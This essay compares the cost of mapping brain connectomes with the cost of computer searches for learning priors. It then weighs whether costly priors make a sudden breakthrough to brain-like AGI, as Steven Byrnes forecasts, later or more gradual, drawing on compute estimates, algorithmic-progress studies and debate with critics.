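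Mapping particular circuits would cost much less. The human hypothalamus, which contains many of the innate drives in Byrnes's account, has a volume of about four cubic centimetres, or about eight mouse brains. At the same price per volume, it would cost about $800 million to map. Smaller projects may also become more common. In October 2026, The Transmitter reported on a $19 million effort to widen access to the technology, in which Bock hopes to apply his high-speed imaging across biology.

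### What wiring leaves out

A connectome made with an electron microscope shows where synapses are, but not directly how strong they are or what they do. Larger synapses in the mouse cortex tend to be stronger, so size is some guide to strength. The FlyWire map also leaves out electrical synapses, through which current passes directly from one neuron to another. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine, can change how a whole circuit behaves without changing its wiring.

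Cell atlases could fill some of these gaps. To make one, researchers measure which genes are active in each of many cells and group similar cells into types. In 2023, a team at the Allen Institute in Seattle sorted about four million mouse brain cells into some 5,300 clusters. A cell's active genes indicate which chemicals it releases, which ones it can detect and how it responds electrically. Lappalainen and colleagues used this kind of information to tell excitation from inhibition, and researchers could identify many other properties by matching an atlas to a connectome.

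Learning rules are harder to recover, because a map shows the wiring at only one moment. Experimenters would have to activate connected neurons with different timing, with and without dopamine, and measure how the connection changes. Grouping connections by cell type makes this more manageable, since the fly's motion circuits contain 1.5 million connections but only about 600 kinds. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* reports that activity in a simple model built from the fly's wiring divides into small, largely independent circuits, so experimenters might be able to study them one at a time. They would still need to stimulate real neurons to find out whether activity in the brain divides in the same way.

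### Growing networks from compact rules

Copying the developmental recipe would take less information than copying adult wiring, if anyone could work the recipe out. Some of it may be very simple. *The exponential distance rule-based network model predicts topology* finds that much of the pattern of connections between regions of the fly brain follows from a rule that connections become exponentially rarer with distance. Specifying that rule takes little more than one number. But the rule describes overall patterns, and Shiu and colleagues' results with a shuffled model suggest that feeding depends on much more specific wiring.

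Engineers have tried inventing their own growth rules. In 2007, Kenneth Stanley introduced networks that take a point's position and output a value for it. These networks readily produce symmetrical and repeating patterns. Later researchers used them to set the connections between neurons in larger networks, based on the positions of the two neurons being connected.

Elias Najarro, Shyam Sudhakaran and Sebastian Risi imitated development more closely in 2023. Their networks start from one or a few neurons. Every neuron runs a copy of the same small program, which exchanges signals with neighbouring neurons and determines whether the neuron divides and how strongly it connects to others. The researchers search for a program whose grown network performs well on a task.

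One difficulty is that neurons running the same program tend to become alike. In 2024, Eleni Nisioti and colleagues at the same Copenhagen university kept them different by letting each new neuron inherit an internal state from its parent and by stopping neighbours from growing at the same time. The grown networks controlled simulated walking bodies about as well as networks whose connections the researchers had optimized directly. This is not yet evidence that growing a network makes it learn faster than a good conventional design.

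These experiments might help researchers recognize a growth rule from the wiring it produces. Hamidi and colleagues used a small network to generate the connections between modules of a larger one. The generated connections were very similar from one pair of modules to the next. When the researchers trained the connections directly instead, they were uncorrelated between pairs, although both kinds of network solved the same tasks. Repeated patterns in a connectome may likewise be a clue that a compact rule produced them.

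Atlases of developing brains could provide more direct evidence about the recipe. bb.lv's *Биологи США установили, что мозг мыши практически неисчерпаем* (2025) describes a study of more than 770,000 cells from the mouse visual cortex that found cell diversity rose sharply after birth. Another study mapped 10.3 million cells from the mouse cortex and found that changing an animal's sensory input during development altered how the cells were organized in different regions, so even an atlas of cell types contains some effects of experience.

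### Separating evolved wiring from learned wiring

An adult connectome reflects both the evolved prior and what the animal has learned. The MICrONS researchers found that neurons in the mouse cortex connect more often if they respond to similar things. Evolution could have built in this pattern, but the researchers also found it in a simple artificial network after ordinary training. An engineer who copied the pattern might therefore be copying something that any learner would develop anyway.

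Comparing several brains can partly separate the two. Where FlyWire overlaps with an earlier map of another fly, the strong connections and the number of cells of each type largely agree, so genes probably determine most of them. The exception is the mushroom body, which the fly uses to learn about smells and whose main neurons vary a great deal between individuals, with some connections close to random. This fits Byrnes's view of learning regions. The male and female maps allow another comparison, because some types of neuron exist in both sexes but connect to different partners.

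For mammals, researchers would want maps of newborns and of animals raised in different conditions. Mapping ten mouse brains at $100 million each would cost a billion dollars. Mapping only the cortex or the reward circuits would be cheaper, and the reward circuits may also be easier to interpret because, according to Byrnes, they change little with experience.

The more serious objection is that a wiring map doesn't by itself explain how a brain works. Biologists have had the worm's connectome for 40 years, but they still can't reliably use it to predict how activity spreads through the worm's 302 neurons. *The digital sphinx*'s reviewers noted that decades of attempts to model the worm have been largely unsatisfying. A mouse's brain is far larger, so biologists could have its connectome for a long time before they can explain how it works.

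Engineers may not need to explain everything, though. The motion circuits in the fly's eye repeat the same wiring in column after column, which is the principle behind convolutional networks and is easy to see in the map. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) inferred from wiring alone that six types of cell help the fly see shapes, and left the prediction for others to test. A few discoveries like these about how the cortex learns could help an AI builder more than an exact simulation of a mouse.

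Whether such discoveries are waiting depends on the cortex's learning algorithm, which is still disputed. One well-studied piece of tissue might be enough if a general rule explains most of the cortex, but if the cortex relies on many special arrangements, researchers would have to map and understand many regions.

### Comparing the price with a computer search

Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 cost about $490 million, or roughly one dollar for every 10^18 FLOP. At that rate, one can convert the compute needed for an evolutionary search into dollars and compare it with the cost of mapping a brain.

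| Way of obtaining priors | Rough price | Time |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's search for a game-playing learning rule | $30,000 | 60 hours |
| Map of a mouse brain with the newest methods | $100 million | 5 years |
| Map of a human hypothalamus at the same price per volume | $800 million | Unknown |
| Map of a mouse brain with the methods of 2023 | $7–21 billion | Up to 17 years |
| Search using 25,000 human lifetimes of computation | $25 billion | Unknown |
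| Map of a human brain at the mouse price | $120–300 billion | Probably decades |
| Evolution's 10^41 FLOP | $10^23 | Not feasible |

A successful search delivers a working learning rule, but the price of a map doesn't include interpreting it, and nobody can say what that would cost. The price of the map itself is fairly predictable, though, while the 25,000 lifetimes are only a guess about how much search a brain-sized learner would take. A failed search might leave nothing useful, but a connectome would remain valuable to medicine and neuroscience even if it never helped anyone build an AI.

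The two approaches also work well together. Lappalainen and colleagues used a connectome to eliminate most of the unknowns and a computer to find the rest. A map of cortical circuits could similarly narrow a search for learning rules by showing which cells receive a teaching signal and which connections could carry it.

If a project to map the whole mouse brain began in 2027 and kept to the five-year schedule, it would finish around 2032, and interpreting the map would take longer. The map can help AI builders only if their systems still lack the brain's way of learning by then. Maps of single regions could arrive earlier, and they may be enough for someone looking for a compact learning algorithm or a reward circuit.

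## Whether costly priors make a sudden breakthrough in efficient AGI less likely

Someone might work out how the cortex learns before anyone finishes mapping a mouse brain. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects a new kind of AI, based on the brain's algorithm, to go from seemingly irrelevant to far beyond human ability within two years. Such a sudden jump seems less likely if the brain's efficiency depends on priors that took a long search to find. The need for these priors could make a breakthrough less likely, later or more gradual, but a later breakthrough could still be sudden.

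### Byrnes's premises

The argument has four main premises:

1. Language models will never become AGI. Byrnes states this as a belief and doesn't defend it in the essay.
2. A fairly simple learning algorithm is enough for general intelligence.
3. Training an AGI with that algorithm takes very little computation.
4. Once such a system can do anything impressive, turning it into a superintelligence takes 0 to 30 person-years of research.

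His evidence for a simple algorithm is the cortex, which he describes as about 100 million repeating units, along with the small genome and the short evolutionary distance between people and chimpanzees.

Thirty person-years is very little compared with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of AI progress in which, by Byrnes's account, researchers and AIs spend millions of person-years crossing the same gap. He expects a smaller gap because a brain-like system wouldn't get its early abilities by imitating human text. He compares it to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games only by playing against itself. Such a system has to reach human level without that imitation, and Byrnes thinks one that can do so could go further with more neurons, faster hardware and many copies. The takeoff therefore wouldn't depend on AI improving its own design.

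One objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable algorithm. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly long after they became possible, but he cites wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. He adds that many mathematical proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover.

### One gaming card

Byrnes guesses that one consumer graphics card could both run a human-level AGI at human speed and train it from scratch. He estimates that the training would take a thousandth of the compute developers used for language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so his figure is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. That is a fiftieth of Cotra's estimate for a human lifetime and close to the bottom of the range that Carlsmith's figures imply.

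The guess builds on an earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), in which Byrnes gave a 75% chance that a gaming PC with an RTX 4090 card could run a human-level AGI. This assumed that people had already spent a few years making the algorithm more efficient. He considered 10^14 FLOP per second a very conservative upper bound on what running an AGI requires, and the card performs about 8.3 × 10^13. At that speed, training would take

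(2 × 10^22) / (8.3 × 10^13) ≈ 2.4 × 10^8 seconds,

or nearly eight years. The card can reach up to 10^15 FLOP per second when it multiplies large, dense tables of numbers, which would cut the time to about eight months. Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten data-centre chips and finish in a couple of weeks. Ten Nvidia H100 chips, at about 10^15 FLOP per second each, would take 23 days, so his figures roughly fit together.

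Byrnes's upper bound on the computing power AGI needs holds only if the brain's algorithm suits the hardware. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that the brain's wiring and activity are sparse, whereas graphics cards reach top speed only on dense tables of numbers. Filling the gaps with zeros would raise the requirement to about 10^17 FLOP per second, a thousand times his bound.

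### Buying sample efficiency with computation

The critic who answered Patel in June 2026 also disputed Byrnes's estimate, arguing that planning and replay mostly save data by using more computation. The critic also expects engineers to need some resource-intensive process of design, search or learning to replace the more peculiar evolved rewards. The critic accepts that the core of intelligence may be simple and that a trained AGI might run on a gaming card, but training one would probably take at least a thousand times more computation than the best consumer card can supply.

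Byrnes replied that his estimate rests mainly on how much computation the brain does and only slightly on its sample efficiency. He also pointed out that a person replaying a memory is mostly not attending to the senses, so replay takes the place of new experience. The brain's lifetime total therefore already includes its planning and replay. If a brain needs only 10^23 FLOP to grow up, a machine running the same algorithm equally efficiently needs no more, however much of that goes to replay. So the critic's argument weakens the case for Byrnes's figure mainly if brains compute more than he thinks or if machines can't run the algorithm as efficiently.

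The thousandfold difference matters a great deal for who could build an AGI, but less for whether the breakthrough is sudden. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of people or groups to be able to train one, while the critic thinks governments could still control AGI by restricting access to large computers. A card running at 10^15 FLOP per second for a year performs about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, and a thousand times that is close to what GPT-4 used. A company could supply that much computation from existing data centres as soon as it had the algorithm.

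A high compute requirement could still make the takeoff slower. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* argued that researchers would first get the new approach working inefficiently on a huge cluster, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, and that this early system could already automate much of AI research.

The interval depends on how fast algorithms improve. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), also by Byrnes, lists three estimates that the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months, so a thousandfold reduction would take five to seven years. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* covers only matching what an earlier system has done. Its estimate is a reduction of perhaps 20-fold in a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold. At those rates, a thousandfold reduction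 would take about 2.3 years, with a range of 1.3 to ten years. All these estimates are based on language models. Byrnes thinks researchers would make a brain-like algorithm efficient early, while it still seemed unimportant.

### Five missing components

Suppose a brain-like learner needs five components that today's systems lack, and together they make learning 100,000 times more efficient. The table shows the gain after each discovery.

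| Components found | Each helps alone, by a factor of ten | Three help alone, two only as a pair | None works without the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

If researchers find one component every three years, they finish after 15 years in every column. But people could see five tenfold improvements along the way, or nothing for 15 years and then a 100,000-fold jump. Knowing how many priors are missing, whether five or fifty, isn't enough to predict which will happen.

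Some columns are harder to reach than others, for the same reason that a 100-bit string is hard to find without partial scores. If each of five components has 100 candidate designs, researchers need at most 500 tests when each component helps alone, but up to 100^5, or ten billion, when none works without the rest. Trial and error is therefore unlikely to produce the jump, and anyone who managed it would probably have used theory or copied a brain.

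How visible the steps are also depends on how good competing systems already are. If language models are a thousand times better than the new approach when it starts, its first three components only bring it level with them, even though each one helps. Outsiders would notice nothing until the fourth. This is close to what Byrnes expects.

### What brains suggest about the components

A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* argued that evolution searches only locally, so the brain's algorithm must consist of innovations that were each useful when they appeared. The cortex might need 20 of them. An AGI built with only a few might be extremely expensive to run or no more capable than an unskilled person, and finding the rest could take years. The reader admitted that one innovation could still account for most of the value.

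Another reader compared the problem to copying a steam engine. Inventors developed it from cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Engineers likewise don't have to follow the order in which evolution developed the brain. The same reader suggested that rats may already have all the fundamental insights. If so, going from rat to human ability would be mostly a matter of size, as the growth of the human brain also suggests.

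Byrnes replied that partial versions wouldn't impress anyone, not that they would be useless. He argued that a system missing an essential part of the brain's design would do nothing that language models can't. An innovation that helped a fish remember where it had fed might have no value in the AI industry, where it would have to compete with language models. Local search is therefore good evidence against the last column of the table, but weak evidence that the public would see the steps coming.

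The steps would be easier to see if developers could add them to existing products. Byrnes doubts that they could, because he thinks the cortex is what matters and that AI researchers already know about the brain's other learning methods. A reader who had modelled the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, held nearly the opposite view. To this reader, the cortex seemed to do roughly what transformers do, and the missing parts lay outside it. AGI would then look like a language model with additions, each of which could improve products that people already use.

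Developers could also train a brain-like system on human text to get useful results sooner. Byrnes objects that making a learner reflexively repeat what it hears would hinder its understanding. But training on text already gives language models much of their ability to learn from a prompt, and companies would have a strong incentive to find a way to use text in brain-like systems too.

The example of AlphaZero doesn't clearly support Byrnes's view either. One reader estimated that programs of this kind need 30 to 300 times more computation to go from a skilled amateur to strongly superhuman play. Chess and Go programs also took many years to pass through the range of human ability.

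### What machine learning suggests

A few changes may account for much of the progress in machine learning, even though its history looks gradual. Earlier estimates put the gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known innovations from small models one at a time and found that these explained less than a factor of ten. They estimated from other studies that the innovations they hadn't tested added less than another factor of ten, which left a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

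*Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the research, attributes most of the gains to innovations that help more as training runs grow. For example, a change might make no difference at 10^18 FLOP but have an advantage that doubles with each tenfold increase in computation. At 10^25 FLOP, it would give a 128-fold advantage, but researchers who tested it only on small models would think it unimportant.

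Such innovations bring gradual progress if computation grows gradually, as it did over those years. But one could cause a jump if someone found it when large data centres already existed and scaled it up within months. The smooth record therefore partly reflects the growth of computers, and it is weaker evidence against a jump from an algorithm found after those data centres are built.

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, are a more recent test. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributes the speedup to these models. One new component was enough to speed up progress, but it didn't take AI from unimpressive to superhuman all at once.

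In a note added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026, Byrnes argues that whatever long series of improvements language models had was due to their heavy reliance on data and computation. He doesn't expect the same of brain-like AGI. He may be right, but then the history of the field gives his forecast little support. Judging by that history, a mixture of small steps and a few large ones is more likely than a single leap.

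### Human evolution as a precedent

Human history is a familiar example of a leap in ability. Brains grew over millions of years, but farming, science and industry arrived in a tiny fraction of that time. On one account, this happened because people became able to learn from one another and pass on what they knew. If a modest change in brains had such a large effect, a modest change in algorithms might too.

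Paul Christiano, an AI-safety researcher, replies that evolution selected for survival and offspring, not technology, and that the abilities behind technology didn't help much with either until late. He thinks progress would have looked continuous if selection had favoured those abilities all along. AI developers always try to make their systems useful, so he doesn't expect their aim to change in a similar way. His reply is less convincing for a line of research that few people fund. Developers are working to make language models more useful, and a brain-like approach may get little of that effort until it can compete.

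The AI researcher Quintin Pope explains the human leap by a difference in speed. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he supposes that a brain makes two updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years, while selection changes the genome once. Before culture, nearly everything an animal learned disappeared when it died. If culture saves even one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns, knowledge grows by

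(1.2 × 10^9) / 10^4 ≈ 120,000

updates per generation, compared with one from evolution. The leap came from no longer throwing so much learning away.

Pope argues that AI training has no comparable waste to eliminate. Developers put most of their computation into training one large model, instead of training millions of small learners and deleting them. They do start each new model from scratch, but it uses far more computation than the last. If training runs grow fivefold each time, all the earlier runs together used only a quarter as much computation as the latest, so even reusing them perfectly would add little.

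In the discussion of *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2*, a reader objected that anyone arguing for smooth AI progress must explain why humans so far surpassed chimpanzees. If Pope is right, the explanation is mostly cultural and doesn't require a sudden improvement in the brain's algorithm.

One kind of waste remains because language models don't keep what they learn from a prompt. Byrnes lists merging what many copies have learned among the advantages an AGI would have over people. A method that did this well could produce a version of the cultural leap, though probably a smaller one, because developers can already record conversations and train on them, while a prehistoric animal's learning left no record.

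This removes human evolution as independent support for a sudden takeoff, but it doesn't refute Byrnes, whose argument doesn't depend on culture. Pope thinks a fast takeoff is still possible if AIs contribute heavily to AI research or gather their own training data, though he expects either route to be less abrupt than the human takeoff.

### Whether AI researchers could pay the search cost

If AI systems did the research, they might find costly priors much sooner than people would. How much sooner depends on what the search consists of. Suppose that half the time goes on thinking and programming and half on waiting for experiments to run. Making the first half 100 times faster would only double the overall speed:

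1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100) ≈ 2.

If thinking and programming took 90% of the time, research would speed up about ninefold. Automated researchers would therefore help most with priors that people can find through theory or small tests, and least with those that can be evaluated only by training a system for a long time. They could exceed the speedup this formula predicts by choosing experiments better and so running fewer of them.

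There is evidence that AI already contributes to AI research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, cites reports of AI advances on hard optimization problems, including some in AI research. Among them are results from AlphaEvolve and help with the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly. But METR warns that these contributions are difficult to compare with human effort and that people mostly report successes. It also finds it hard to estimate acceleration from developers' assessments of how well Anthropic's Mythos Preview does AI research. Faster progress on benchmarks doesn't establish that AI is speeding up research either, since Epoch AI attributes it to reasoning models, which people could have developed without much help from AI.

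Even a known speed-up would leave the consequences uncertain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* says that innovations which help more at large scale can support an argument either for or against runaway progress in software. If the best ideas help only in enormous training runs, a million automated researchers would have to wait for the same computers. But AI research might also speed up if those runs kept revealing better ideas. In the discussion of *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2*, one participant expects software alone to yield a factor of 10 to 1,000, probably over six to 12 months, before slow hardware changes become necessary.

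Byrnes expects language models to remain research tools, much like search engines or programming libraries, and doubts that they will find the new algorithm by themselves. If they did, capable AI would already have changed the world by then. That would make his scenario of a small group surprising an unprepared world less likely, though the algorithm could still improve just as quickly once found.

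### Chance, date and abruptness

Costly priors have different effects depending on why they are costly.

| Why the priors are costly | Chance of finding them within 25 years | Date | Abruptness |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are many, but each helps alone | Slightly lower | Later | Lower |
| They are useless until combined | Much lower | Much later | Higher |
| Each test takes a long training run | Lower | Later, until computation becomes cheaper | Little direct effect |
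| The finished system needs a large data centre | Little changed | Slightly later | Lower at first |
| They concern human-like motives only | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The last row matters because Byrnes thinks ability requires few of the innate drives that make people kind or sociable. If the priors that took evolution the most search to find are mostly drives like these, they would not delay a takeoff or soften it.

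Estimates of the date vary widely. Byrnes says that the new approach will probably take five to 25 years. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* saw no compelling reason to expect it within ten years, even if language models stall, because neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding its core algorithm. Another reader gave AGI about a 20% chance within ten years if language models stall, because researchers can now afford many experiments that each use as much computation as a human lifetime. This reader put a lifetime at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 in 2030. When asked why evolution's total computation wasn't a better guide, the reader gave it some weight but considered evolution extremely inefficient.

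At those prices, the cost of a search using 25,000 lifetimes, the rough guess from the computer experiments, would fall from $5 billion to $750 million in five years. At this rate, a search that costs ten times too much today would become affordable in about six years, so its cost would delay the breakthrough but not prevent it.

A delay can also make the takeoff sharper. If prices kept falling at the same rate for ten years, the same money would buy about 44 times more computation, and neuroscientists would have published more of the details an engineer might need. Whoever then found the last component could scale it up further and faster than anyone can today. Better language models would make the takeoff less sharp, by raising the standard a new approach has to beat and perhaps by finding some of the components first.

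Costly priors are therefore a good reason to expect a breakthrough later than Byrnes's shorter timelines, but a weaker reason to expect a gradual one. Gradual progress also requires components that each help on their own, and enough people working with them to notice that they help.
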